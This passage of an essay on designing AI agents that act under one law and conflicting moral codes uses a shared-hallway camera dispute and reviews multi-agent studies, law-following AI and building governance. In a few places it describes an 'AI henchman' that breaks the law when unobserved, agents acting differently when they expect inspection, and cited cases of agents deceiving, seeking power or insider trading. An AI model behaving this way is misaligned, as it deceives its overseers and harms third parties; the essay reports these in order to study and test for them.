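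The game also favours uniformity by design, since everyone earns the maximum once all residents share one code, whichever it is. A's members would be unlikely to see universal recording as a success. The game leaves out the visitor as well, whom B's members film without his consent however well the residents get on.

### Conventions among language models

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested something close to the version with random encounters, using populations of 24 language-model agents. In each step, two randomly paired agents each picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see its last five encounters, but its instructions did not mention a wider population.

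All four models tested settled on one letter for the whole population, three of them by the fifteenth round. Populations of up to 200 agents did so too. This happened because agents usually gave up a letter after one failure, which prevents two practices from lasting while the agents mix. In detailed tests of one model with two letters, agents that failed to match in their first encounter switched letters 97.3 per cent of the time, and agents that matched repeated their letter 99.4 per cent of the time.

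A population can come to favour a letter that its agents did not prefer at the start. Agents without any memory chose Q and M about equally often, but whole populations settled on M more often than on Q. The preference appeared as agents responded to their past successes and failures. If moral codes spread in a similar way, one code's success would be poor evidence that more people had found it convincing to begin with.

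Ashery and colleagues then took populations that had already agreed on one letter and added committed agents, which always used the rival letter. Enough committed agents converted everyone else, but the number needed varied widely with the model and the letter. In one case, 2 per cent of the population was enough, or a single agent in a population of 48. In another, 67 per cent were needed. With one model, the population abandoned the weaker letter even without committed agents. Earlier experiments with people had suggested a threshold of about 25 per cent. These results therefore cannot be used to predict whether a determined fifth of the building would convert the rest.

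When the committed agents were too few to convert the others, they kept using their own letter. This is the closest the experiment comes to two codes lasting among agents who mix, and it happens only because the researchers fixed the committed agents' behaviour.

A naming convention is weak evidence about a moral code because the only reason to prefer one letter is that others choose it. An awkward conversation with Ben does not make Ana start recording. Both sides in the hallway are committed, whereas the experiment mixed committed agents with others who would give up their letter once it stopped working. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, add that the agents were otherwise alike, and argue that members of a society need objectives of their own, which they can pursue even when these conflict with others' objectives. The four models are also old, dating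 from 2024 or earlier.

### Learning agents with different moral rewards

In *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) gave agents different values that the agents could not abandon. Sixteen agents played the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players cooperates or defects. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 points and the other gets none.

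In each of 30,000 episodes, every agent looked at what the others had done most recently, chose a partner and played one game. The agents learned from rewards which partners to choose and how to play. Selfish agents learned from their own points alone. The other eight types learned from a moral reward instead:

| Type | Moral reward | Opposite type |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Rises with the two players' total points | Rises as the total falls |
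| Deontological | Loses 5 for defecting against a partner who last cooperated | Gains 5 for the same act |
| Equality | Rises as the two players' points become more equal | Rises as they become less equal |
| Kindness | Gains 5 for cooperating | Gains 5 for defecting |

Tennant and colleagues compared nine populations, each with eight agents of one type and one agent of every other type. By the end, cooperation reached about 70 per cent where utilitarian or kind agents were the majority, and about 60 per cent where deontological agents were. Selfish agents mostly learned to defect, but they cooperated almost 40 per cent of the time in the population with an equality-minded majority. The majority's values can therefore sometimes change how an agent behaves without changing that agent's values.

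Deontological agents scored the fewest points, although they almost always cooperated when they were the majority. They lost moral reward only when they defected against a partner who had last cooperated, so they learned that the safest choice was a partner who had last defected. With these partners, their moral reward was zero whatever they did, so they never learned from it to protect themselves. Aggressive and anti-utilitarian agents exploited them repeatedly and went unpunished.

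A camera agent could go wrong in the same way. If its designer penalises it only for filming neighbours who keep their own cameras off, the agent could avoid every penalty by dealing only with neighbours who film everybody. It would never break its norm, but its owner would be filmed all day.

In the earlier paper *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (2019), purely selfish agents learned to cooperate when they could choose whom to play with. A selfish agent wants a cooperative partner, so cooperating makes an agent more attractive. But Tennant and colleagues found that this incentive weakens when agents want different things from a partner. For example, agents that aim for a low total avoided the cooperative deontological agents.

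How well each type of agent did also depends on how success is measured. Selfish and anti-social agents generally earned more points than pro-social ones, but deontological agents often scored well on their own moral reward, especially among other deontological agents. The deontological type would probably disappear if agents copied whoever had the most points, but it might last if they judged success by their own values.

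The researchers fixed every agent's type, so the experiment cannot show which of these would happen, and all nine types were still present at the end. Few people have a moral code like any of the four anti-social types, and the agents never blamed one another. The study is best read as evidence about who benefits when agents with different values mix and choose partners, which affects how much pressure each group is under to change or leave.

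### Language models with different moral types

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Are We Moral?*, let moral types die out. They simulated a small society of hunter-gatherers in which language models controlled the agents. Agents could gather plants, hunt together, share food, talk, rob and fight. They lost health over time and died if it ran out. Each run began with eight agents, two of each moral type:

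- Selfish agents cared only about themselves, although they did reproduce.
- Kin-focused agents also cared about their relatives.
- Reciprocal agents cared about those who showed similar concern for others.
- Universal agents cared about everyone.

Children always inherited their parents' type. Zhou and colleagues ran the simulation 20 times in four settings and recorded which types still had a living member at step 80. In the standard setting, food was plentiful, agents had two rounds of communication and sharing before acting, and everyone could see everyone else's type.

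| Setting | Runs | Universal survived | Reciprocal survived | Kin-focused survived | Selfish survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| One round of communication | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Hidden types | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Moral types survived 34 times in total over 20 runs, so some runs must have ended with more than one type. The clearest case is the setting with hidden types, where universal agents survived all four runs, so any reciprocal or kin-focused agents that survived did so alongside them. Different moral types can therefore share a society for some time even when nobody separates them. However, populations in the standard setting ended with only about 12 agents on average, and a type counted as surviving even if only one member was left. Some types may have been about to die out at step 80.

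In the standard setting, universal agents helped everyone early on, and kin-focused agents used this help to raise large families. When food was scarce, reciprocal agents shared within coalitions and excluded those who gave nothing back. Selfish agents sometimes attacked one another as rivals, and kin-focused agents attacked selfish ones before they could become a threat. Differences in values thus led to killing under scarcity, presumably because food eaten by one agent was no longer available to others.

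Zhou and colleagues also argue that universal agents do best when judging others is difficult, because they help everyone and so cannot misjudge whom to help. The runs with hidden types fit this argument, but the runs with less communication do not, since reciprocal agents survived three of those and universal agents only two. Reciprocal agents are also supposed to suffer when types are hidden, yet they survived half of those runs and only a quarter of the standard runs, in which types were visible. With four or eight runs per setting, such differences could easily be due to chance.

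Another language model inferred the agents' moral types from their behaviour and was right 89 per cent of the time, so the agents did act on the types they had been given. But the types differ in how many others an agent cares about. They don't conflict in the way the codes of A and B do, where one requires an act that the other forbids. Agents also cannot persuade one another to change type, and the society has no institutions where they could take a dispute.

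Other recent work is less informative about coexistence. *Human Values Matter* (2026) strengthened or weakened particular values in communities of language models and found that this could make a community more or less stable. In its main comparison, every agent in a community received the same setting, so it did not test the effect of rival values within a community.

*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) tested language models in dilemmas where the moral choice and the profitable one differed. By the study's measure, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet behaved more morally than DeepSeek-R1. A model's consistency across opponents also depended on the game. If the residents bought their camera agents from different companies, the agents might therefore differ morally in ways that no resident had chosen.

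### Ranchers who ignored the law of trespass

In *Of Coase and Cattle* (1986), the legal scholar Robert Ellickson studied how people in rural Shasta County, California, dealt with cattle that strayed onto a neighbour's land. In "open range" areas, the cattle's owner was generally not legally liable for accidental trespass on unfenced land, while in "closed range" areas the owner had to pay for any damage. The county's elected board could change an area from one to the other, and had closed parts of the range dozens of times since 1945.

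These changes made no visible difference to how neighbours settled a trespass. Nearly everyone held that owners were responsible for their animals, whatever the law said. One rancher told Ellickson that a cattleman was morally obliged to fence his animals in to protect a neighbour's crops, even in open range. Ignorance of the law can't fully explain this, because 21 of 25 landowners correctly said which kind of range they lived in.

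The neighbours had a well-understood series of responses to stray livestock. A person who found a stray animal phoned its owner, who was supposed to apologise and fetch it quickly. People put up with minor damage because they expected their own animals to stray some day. If one neighbour caused repeated trouble, the others gossiped about him. Then they might threaten to harm the animals, and a few did. Some residents complained to county officials, but people rarely asked for money and even more rarely sued. In most years, nobody in the county filed a lawsuit over trespassing livestock.

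Ellickson attributes this to the many continuing ties between rural neighbours. They also dealt with one another over water, fences and the volunteer fire department, so each could keep a rough mental account of who owed whom. When the rancher Frank Ellis let his cattle eat several tons of Larry Brennan's hay, he offered to replace it. Brennan refused, partly because he preferred to keep Ellis in his debt.

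Such accounts worked badly with people who did not care what the neighbours thought. Ellis was one of them, and neither gossip nor a report to the cattlemen's association impressed him. Another neighbour eventually took him to court and campaigned to close the range that Ellis used. Both trespass disputes in the area that reached lawyers involved people whom other residents regarded as outsiders to local customs.

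The evidence comes mainly from interviews with people who were unusually active in local politics. But court records and insurance adjusters support the claim that formal cases were rare, and the example shows convincingly that a moral norm can last for decades beside a law that differs from it. The norm was sometimes harsher than the law. Killing a neighbour's trespassing cattle was a crime in California, yet some ranchers thought it justified after a warning. In the hallway, a neighbour might similarly feel entitled to tape over Ben's lens.

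Shasta County is a less useful example for rival moral codes, because most residents shared the norm and the offenders merely failed to live up to it. Mental accounts work only if people agree to some extent about what counts as a debt. If Ben films Ana every evening, she thinks his debt to her is growing, while he thinks he is protecting her at his own expense and that she owes him. Years of dealing with each other could make both more resentful, although the same ties would give each a reason to look for a compromise.

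### Conditions that favour coexistence

Interacting mostly within one's own group helps different moral codes coexist, most clearly when people gain by matching those around them. In the matching game, a small minority can keep its code if more than half of its members' encounters are with one another. Even this partial separation reduces the contact through which groups trade and learn what each other wants.

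Agents that can choose their partners can create some of this separation themselves. Ana can leave her spare key with another member of A and still deal with Ben in other matters. Whether this choice helps a group depends on what its members look for in a partner. Tennant's deontological agents, for example, chose the partners who exploited them. Agents also need usable information about others to choose well. A camera agent could publish its owner's moral code, which would help neighbours find agreeable partners but also help anyone who wanted to shun or exploit people with that code.

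Codes also coexist more easily when following one has little effect on people who hold another. Two families with different rules about food can share a landing for years. But if B's members use a camera that films everyone who passes, A's members have a reason to change what B's members do, not just to avoid them. Greater separation may not remove that reason, because A's members would still object to the filming of visitors if they moved to another floor.

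When their differences do cause conflict, the parties need a procedure for settling it that both sides accept. Lee and colleagues list rules for settling conflicts as one of the features that make a group of AI agents a society. There is little evidence for this condition, despite its importance. None of the simulations gave agents with rival values a court or a mediator and compared the results with a society without one. The ranchers had a successful procedure, but they also agreed on who was at fault. A and B would need one that worked without that agreement, such as a vote or a ruling on when the cameras may run.

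The hallway meets few of these conditions. All the residents have to use it, they cannot choose who walks past, and every recording affects someone else. Strong conviction may help both codes last there even if one group is small, but it also makes a compromise harder to accept. The two groups could probably live together more easily if the dispute were about cameras inside their own flats, where each family could follow its own code and visitors could decide whether to come in.

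## How to design an agent that acts under one law and several moral codes

Each camera agent has to do something when a visitor walks into the hallway, even if the residents never agree on a procedure, so its designer must decide beforehand how much weight to give the statute, the owner's moral code and the neighbours' codes. Three policies have supporters. A law-first agent refuses illegal acts and otherwise carries out its owner's instructions. A loyal agent also acts on its owner's values, within the law, when it has no instructions. A local agent follows the norms of the place it is in.

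### What supporters of each policy want

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, argue that AI agents should serve their owners but refuse to break the law for them. They contrast this with an "AI henchman", which breaks the law whenever that benefits its owner and it expects to get away with it. While the ban on recording is in force, a henchman might record in a building where nobody reports breaches and stop in one where many neighbours do. A law-following agent would leave the camera off in both, because it treats the law as a reason in itself, as people with Hart's internal point of view do.

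The proposal builds on the law governing people who act for others. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that human agents keep their own duty to obey the law when they work for someone else, so an employer cannot profit by having employees harm outsiders. O'Keefe and colleagues would give AI agents legal duties too, but no rights. The owner could still be liable, so a neighbour with a complaint about Ben's camera would not have to choose between holding Ben responsible and holding his software responsible.

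An agent can break the law while following its owner's instructions, even if the owner never asks it to. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes a start-up founder who assigns market research, a product prototype and an investor pitch to three unsupervised agents. One agent may breach the terms of the websites it copies from, another may infringe patents, and the third may mislead investors with its forecasts.

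Developers could instead build their own ethical constraints into agents. O'Keefe and colleagues object that this gives a small group of companies too much influence over everyone's values. They cite Google's image generator Gemini, which in early 2024 portrayed German soldiers of 1943 as racially diverse and drew couples of other races but refused to draw white couples. They think democratically made law is a more legitimate constraint. People also largely agree on where to find the law, its rules tend to be clearer than ethical maxims, and courts can settle disputes about it.

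O'Keefe and colleagues do not claim that obeying the law is enough, or that an agent must obey every law perfectly. They think it matters much more that agents refrain from murder than from jaywalking. They also think the case for law-following agents is strongest in government. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, similarly describe compliance with law as a "lower bound" that other methods can build on.

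One way to build on it is to make each agent loyal to its user. Kolt and colleagues mention proposals to give AI systems a fiduciary duty, like a trustee's, to act strictly in their users' interests while avoiding wrongdoing. O'Keefe and colleagues add that if agents reliably followed the law, developers and users could safely give them a wider variety of values. Ben's agent would then record because B's code requires it, and Ana's would leave her camera off.

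The local agent fits Leibo and colleagues' theory that people act on a learned sense of what suits the situation. If Ben moved to a building where nobody filmed the hallway, his agent would stop filming, even though his values had not changed. Kolt and colleagues see law as similarly dependent on the situation, since it sets different rules for company directors, trustees and officials.

### Gaps, doubts and strict obedience

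The first version of the hallway case has a legal gap because the law permits recording without settling whether Ben's agent should record. A law-first agent follows Ben's instructions, and if he has given none, it has no basis for choosing. A loyal agent can apply B's code. A local agent has to determine which of the hallway's two norms to follow.

Unclear law is a different problem from silent law. Suppose the ban covers "recording", and Ben's camera shows a live picture that nobody stores. His agent could interpret the ban itself, but O'Keefe and colleagues worry that agents might reach very unorthodox conclusions and act on them. They find it more appealing for the agent to predict what a court would decide. The prediction would have to leave out improper influences, such as the agent's ability to bribe a judge or hide evidence. This approach would work badly for rules that seldom come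 before a court, including many that bind only the government.

The designer still has to choose a method of interpretation. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, ask whether an agent should interpret a law by its ordinary meaning (textualism) or by its aim (purposivism). A textualist agent might conclude that a live picture is not a recording and so is not covered by the ban, while a purposivist agent might switch the camera off because it concludes that the ban protects visitors from being watched.

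If all agents follow the courts, legal interpretation becomes more centralised. Rulings now spread slowly and unevenly, as lawyers read them and people decide how to respond. But if a single judge ruled that live pictures count as recordings, law-following agents could turn off thousands of cameras overnight. O'Keefe and colleagues recognise this danger and suggest that panels of judges chosen at random from around the country should hear such disputes first.

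Strict obedience would also remove some leeway that people rely on. Lawmakers often write rules expecting officials to enforce them only partly. Kolt and colleagues describe a self-driving car that obeys every traffic law, even in a medical emergency when a human driver would break the speed limit. In the building, a strictly law-first agent would never make even the brief parcel recordings that neighbours might tolerate. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore leave open how much legal risk an agent may take, and note that legal systems probably need some disobedience to develop.

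### Unjust laws, several jurisdictions and third parties

Some laws are so unjust that an agent ought not to follow them. Kolt and colleagues say that a robustly aligned AI system clearly will not comply with laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. They find other cases harder, such as a tax law that mainly hurts a minority with too little political power to change it. Letting agents choose which laws to follow could undermine the equal application of law, but an agent that never resisted any law would also be dangerous. Designers could respond by making agents respect internationally recognised human rights even where national law violates them.

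Suppose a statute ordered residents to film every visitor from one ethnic group. A law-first agent could refuse only if it had an exception to its policy. A loyal agent would need one too, even if Ben objected to the filming, because it acts on his values only within the law. A local agent might refuse in a building whose residents opposed the statute but comply in one whose residents supported it. None of the three policies reliably protects the visitors without a further principle that overrides it.

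The ban on recording is a more ordinary case, in which B's members merely think the law is mistaken. If Ben's agent refuses to record, Ben can still press the button himself and answer for it in court. People can therefore still commit civil disobedience when their agents refuse to break the law, provided they can operate the equipment without them.

An agent may also face the laws of several places at once. The building could be in one country, the server that stores the footage in another, and the visitor's home in a third. Kolt and colleagues list all these connections, along with the locations of the developer and the user, as possible grounds for deciding whose law applies. They also ask whether legislators, courts, developers or users should make that decision. An agent could use location data and an up-to-date legal database to apply the decision, but it couldn't work out from them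 which connection ought to count.

Loyalty adds a risk, because a loyal agent could store Ben's footage wherever the law was most lenient and still claim to act legally. A local agent can easily tell which law applies to the filming, which happens in the hallway, but not which applies to footage that people watch from several countries. Obeying the strictest law works when the laws only prohibit things, but it fails if one country requires Ben to keep the footage for a month and another requires him to delete it after a week.

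The last difficulty is the visitor's moral code. A law-first agent protects him only as far as the law does. A loyal agent considers the visitor's objection only if Ben cares about it or it could cause Ben trouble. A local agent considers it if the hallway's norms require it, but residents may have developed those norms without thinking of visitors.

O'Keefe and colleagues report that some workshop contributors proposed a broader form of loyalty, in which an agent owes duties to many parties, perhaps including the general public, and tries to balance them. This describes the camera agent's position more accurately, since its recordings affect Ana and the visitor as well as Ben. But the agent would need some way to weigh consent against safety, and A and B differ on how to do that.

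### A decision procedure

A designer can make any of these policies easier to check by having the agent go through the same steps each time:

1. **Find the applicable law.** The agent determines which jurisdictions matter and whether their laws require, forbid or permit the act. It also checks for exceptions, such as a defence of necessity, and notes any serious doubt.
2. **Identify whose codes the act touches.** These include the owner's code, the codes of people whom the act affects, and those of groups with norms about it.
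3. **Tag each norm with its holder.** The agent stores "A forbids recording without consent" instead of "recording without consent is wrong".
4. **Look for an act that breaks none of the norms.** The agent considers waiting, asking or doing something more limited, as well as the act that it first had in mind.
5. **If there is no such act, apply a stated ranking or refer the choice to a person.** The designer and owner choose the ranking or the person beforehand, and the neighbours can find out which it is.
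6. **Record the reason.** The agent notes the facts, the norms with their holders, the options it considered, and the ranking or person that settled the matter.

The tags let the agent represent conflicting moral codes without becoming inconsistent itself, as da Rocha Costa's separate moral models do. They also make errors easier to correct. If A's members come to accept a nod as consent, the agent can update A's norm without changing B's.

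The agent should not guess a visitor's code from his appearance. O'Keefe and colleagues warn in the workshop proceedings that an agent might learn from data that men commit more violent crimes, and then refuse a man's request that it would grant to a woman. A camera agent could make a similar mistake if it learned that people who dress a certain way usually belong to A. It can avoid this by asking the visitor whether he agrees to the recording.

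When an agent refers a choice to a person, whom it asks can decide the outcome, though this may not be obvious. If Ben's agent always asks Ben, B's code will usually prevail, and if it always asks Ana, A's code usually will. The residents could name someone both groups accept, but such a person may be hard to find and will not always be available. Frequent referrals would also remove much of the benefit of having an agent.

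The record of reasons is modelled on a strength of legal institutions. Kolt and colleagues point out that judges and officials often have to explain their decisions, which makes them easier to supervise. But a language model's explanation may not describe what produced its choice. O'Keefe and colleagues want a way to distinguish an honest attempt to follow a reasonable reading of the law from a rationalisation. Argument graphs, which set out a legal argument step by step, would let a neighbour check whether the stated reasons support the decision, but they would not prove that the agent had acted on those reasons.

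### Both versions of the hallway case

Suppose the law permits recording and a visitor rings the bell. Ben's agent finds no legal duty either way. It then lists B's norm, which requires recording, and A's norm, which forbids recording without consent. The best time to look for an act that breaks neither is before the visitor comes in, because B's norm applies as soon as someone is in the hallway. The agent can ask for his consent over the intercom and, if he agrees, record him without breaking either norm.

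If the visitor refuses, Ben could let him in and record him, which breaks A's norm, or let him in without recording, which breaks B's. Keeping him outside would satisfy both codes, but Ben invited him, and a visitor should not have to choose between being filmed and standing in the rain. Meeting him at the street door would not help, since they would still have to walk through the hallway. The agent must therefore move on to the ranking.

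Under the ban, asking for consent makes no difference, because the statute and B's code conflict either way. Ben could escort the visitor or install brighter lights, which might serve B's aim of safety, but B's norm requires a recording and so he would still breach it. The agent has to use its ranking again, and the three policies produce these results:

| Situation | Law-first agent | Loyal agent | Local agent |
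|---|---|---|---|
| Law permits recording; visitor agrees | Records | Records | Records |
| Law permits recording; visitor refuses | Follows Ben's instruction; asks him if there is none | Records, because Ben holds B's code | Follows the house rule if there is one; otherwise refers the choice to the residents |
| Law forbids recording | Camera stays off | Camera stays off | Camera stays off if residents generally obey the ban; may record if they ignore it |

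In the middle row, law-first and loyal agents differ only when Ben has given no instruction. If he has told his agent to record everyone, both kinds of agent will. Ana's loyal agent would leave her camera off here, but Ben's camera would still film the visitor. The choice between law-first and loyal agents therefore matters less to the visitor than who owns the cameras along his route.

In the bottom row, the law-first and loyal agents agree, and the local agent may depart from them. Even if its supporters counted the statute as one of the norms of the hallway, the local agent would have to choose when the statute conflicted with the neighbours' shared norm. In Shasta County, Ellickson found neighbours whose shared norm differed from the law of trespass for decades. A local agent there would sometimes break the law because the neighbours did, unless it always put the statute first, which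 would make it a law-first agent.

A stated ranking also lets people predict and challenge the result. For a visitor who refuses, the loyal agent's record might read: "Law permits. A forbids. B requires. No option satisfies both. Owner's code applied." Ana would still think the recording was wrong, but she would know that the agent had noticed the lack of consent and followed Ben's code anyway. She could complain to Ben or propose a house rule instead of reporting a faulty camera. The record should leave out the visitor's name unless someone needs it, since A's members might reasonably object to a list of people who refused to be filmed.

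### Whether language-model agents follow rules

The procedure is only useful if agents carry it out. There is more evidence that language models can reason about law than that they obey it. In the workshop proceedings, O'Keefe and colleagues report that GPT-5 scored almost 20 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 on LegalBench, a leading test of legal skill. In 2022, GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B in law school exams, while OpenAI's later model o3 earned several A+ grades. These results suggest that an agent could often find and interpret the ban on recording. But a henchman needs the same skill, at least to judge which breaches its owner could get away with.

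Language models can also resemble people in how they judge what is reasonable. The proceedings describe a study of whether failing to take a precaution counts as negligent. Human jurors gave much more weight to how common the precaution was than to how expensive or effective it would be, and language models did the same. A camera agent that judged this way might find a camera more reasonable just because more neighbours had one. This could help a local agent recognise a building's customs, but could also lead it to treat a widespread breach of the ban as acceptable.

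Kolt and colleagues observe that, with few exceptions, existing tests measure legal skill rather than compliance. They cite several compliance tests on narrow areas, such as the European Union's data protection rules and its AI Act. They also cite a 2024 study by Scheurer and colleagues in which AI systems engaged in insider trading. One better test they suggest is to have an agent build a website and check whether it copies protected content or asks permission to use it. Testers would need to repeat the task because a language model may act differently each time. They could also compare the agent's compliance with that of people doing the same work.

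A test for the hallway could separately vary whether the ban is in force and whether the agent believes an inspector is watching. Ben would tell the agent to record in every run. A law-following agent should record without the ban and refuse with it, whether or not it expects an inspection. A henchman would refuse only when it expected to be caught. A tester who ran only the inspected cases could not tell the two apart. The tester could then add A's and B's codes to see whether the agent looks for consent when the law leaves the choice open.

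Other research examines what might lead an agent to break a rule. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) is about how framing, context and social signals affect compliance. Lee and colleagues cite research in which agents sometimes sought power or deceived others when their goals conflicted with the ethical norms they had been given. In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, moral behaviour differed between models when the moral choice was not the profitable one. The hallway agent would face these pressures too, but none of these studies has tested a statute, an owner's code and a rival code together.

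Developers may also train their models to pass a test without making them more law-abiding in general. Kolt and colleagues therefore recommend that independent researchers look for violations in situations the standard tests don't cover.

Lee and colleagues point out that aligning agents one by one does not guarantee that a population of them will be aligned. A designer therefore has to consider the rules that agents share as well as the policy each one follows.

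### Laws that leave someone able to prevent harm

Agents who all obey the law can still cause harm through their combined actions. *A Graph-Theoretical Perspective on Law Design for Multiagent Systems* (Shi and Naumov, 2025) studies how to write laws that deal with such harm while banning as little as possible. In its example, factories *a*, *b* and *c* must each dump waste into a river once every three days. The fish survive if one or two factories dump on the same day, but die if all three do.

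A law in this model is just a list of banned actions. It is "useful" if the fish cannot die as long as everyone obeys. It is "gap-free" if, whenever the fish die, someone either broke the law or had a lawful action that would have saved them without needing an agreement with the other factories, provided those obeyed the law. Shi and Naumov compare these laws:

| Banned actions | Can the fish die if everyone obeys? | Who has a lawful action that saves them without an agreement? |
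|---|---|---|
| Each factory may use only its own assigned day | No | All three |
| *a* on day 1, *b* on day 2, *c* on day 3 | No | All three |
| *a* on day 1, *b* on day 2 | Yes, on day 3 | All three |
| *a* on day 1 | Yes, on days 2 and 3 | *b* and *c* |
| None | Yes, on any day | Nobody |

Of the gap-free laws, the one with a single ban leaves the factories the most freedom. Either *b* or *c* can keep the fish safe by dumping on day 1, because *a* may not dump that day. The factories can still agree on another schedule that suits their production better. If they fail to agree and all dump on day 2, *b* and *c* are responsible, because each could have chosen day 1. Without a law, no factory could be sure of saving the fish, so none would be responsible in this sense.

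The useful laws have a simple mathematical description. Let $\mathbb{P}$ be the set of outcomes to prevent, and $S(\delta)$ the set of actions that together make up an outcome $\delta$. A law $L$ is useful exactly when

$$L \cap S(\delta) \neq \varnothing \quad \text{for every } \delta \in \mathbb{P}$$

A useful law must ban at least one action from every harmful combination. The actions and harmful combinations form a hypergraph, which can be drawn with each action as a point and each harmful combination as a loop around its points. Finding the smallest useful law means choosing as few points as possible so that every loop contains at least one of them. The river has three harmful combinations, no two of which share an action, so a useful law needs at least three bans.

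Shi and Naumov prove that finding the smallest law of either kind is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. They also show that existing approximation methods can efficiently find laws reasonably close to the smallest. A city with thousands of interacting agents could use these methods instead of searching for the smallest law.

The approach would suit some disputes in the building. Suppose Ben, Carl and Dora each need to film a delivery once every three days, and the residents don't want all three cameras filming on the same day because the combined recordings would show a visitor's whole route. Banning Ben from filming on day 1 would be enough for a gap-free law, because Carl or Dora could then always prevent the complete recording by choosing day 1. But counting bans doesn't explain why the only ban should apply to Ben, or why only Carl and Dora should be responsible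 if everyone films on day 2, and all three might object.

The method also requires people to agree on which outcomes to prevent before it can find an efficient rule for preventing them. For A, the outcome to prevent is recording a visitor who has not consented. For B, it is a visit without a recording. If the residents put both on the list, Ben's camera produces a prohibited outcome whether or not it records a visitor who refuses. A useful law would have to ban both recording him and not recording him.

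The model also leaves out what agents want. Carl may have a lawful way to prevent the complete recording and still choose not to use it. A gap-free law ensures that the residents can hold someone responsible afterwards, but it doesn't ensure that anyone prevents the harm.

### A constitution for the building's agents

Designers could add a check that works regardless of the goals of each agent in a building. Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, starts from the fact that owners, occupants, operators and regulators increasingly use separate agents to pursue conflicting interests in the same building. Making each agent safe individually does not determine what happens when they interact, or who is responsible for a result that no single agent chose.

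He therefore proposes a constitution, by which he means a list of machine-readable higher-order rules. These rules bind every agent in the building, whoever made the agent. They govern how people make, amend and repeal lower-order rules, such as energy tariffs, temperature ranges and access rights. They are harder to change than the lower-order rules. A system separate from the agents enforces the constitution while the building is running.

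That system is a digital twin, a continuously updated computer model of the building. It stands between the agents' decisions and the equipment that carries them out, and the equipment does not execute commands that break the rules. This is regimentation, like the locked shutter, but Ghoroghi wants the verifier to do more than an ordinary safety lock. It should be independent of the agents it checks, report its uncertainty, give reasons, and allow appeals and remedies.

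In the hallway case, the constitution might forbid cameras from filming inside a neighbour's flat and require a two-thirds vote to change that rule. An ordinary majority could set the hours for hallway cameras. When the legislature banned recording, the residents would add the ban to the verifier's rules, and Ben's camera would stay off whether his agent was law-first, loyal or local. In the first version of the case, the type of agent would still affect what it did wherever the house rules left it a choice.

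A verifier can check physical facts, such as the temperature of a room or whether a camera is on, much better than it can check whether a nod was consent or a stranger is a threat. Ghoroghi accepts that faulty sensors or errors in the model could make the verifier block a permitted act or allow a forbidden one, and asks who should audit it. An appeal would come too late during an attack near the lift, so the residents would need an emergency override, with a review afterwards to discourage B's members from calling every visit an emergency.

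Ghoroghi takes his argument for hard-to-change rules from the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock. They argued that people who disagree about particular outcomes may still agree on general rules if they do not know what position they will be in later. This could work in a building where tenants come and go, because B's members might accept protections for minorities in case they become one. It is less likely to work if B expects to keep its majority. The rules could also entrench B's view if B wrote them before A's members moved in.

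His proposal is a research agenda, so it does not yet show that such a building would run better than one with ordinary house rules and separate safety checks. People would also have to decide what the verifier enforces. Kolt expects AI agents to help write, interpret and enforce law as well as obey it, and Kolt and colleagues warn that agents could end up writing the rules that govern them without legitimate authority. The residents' agents could draft a camera rule and point out where it conflicts with A's or B's code, but the residents themselves would have to vote on it before the verifier enforced it.
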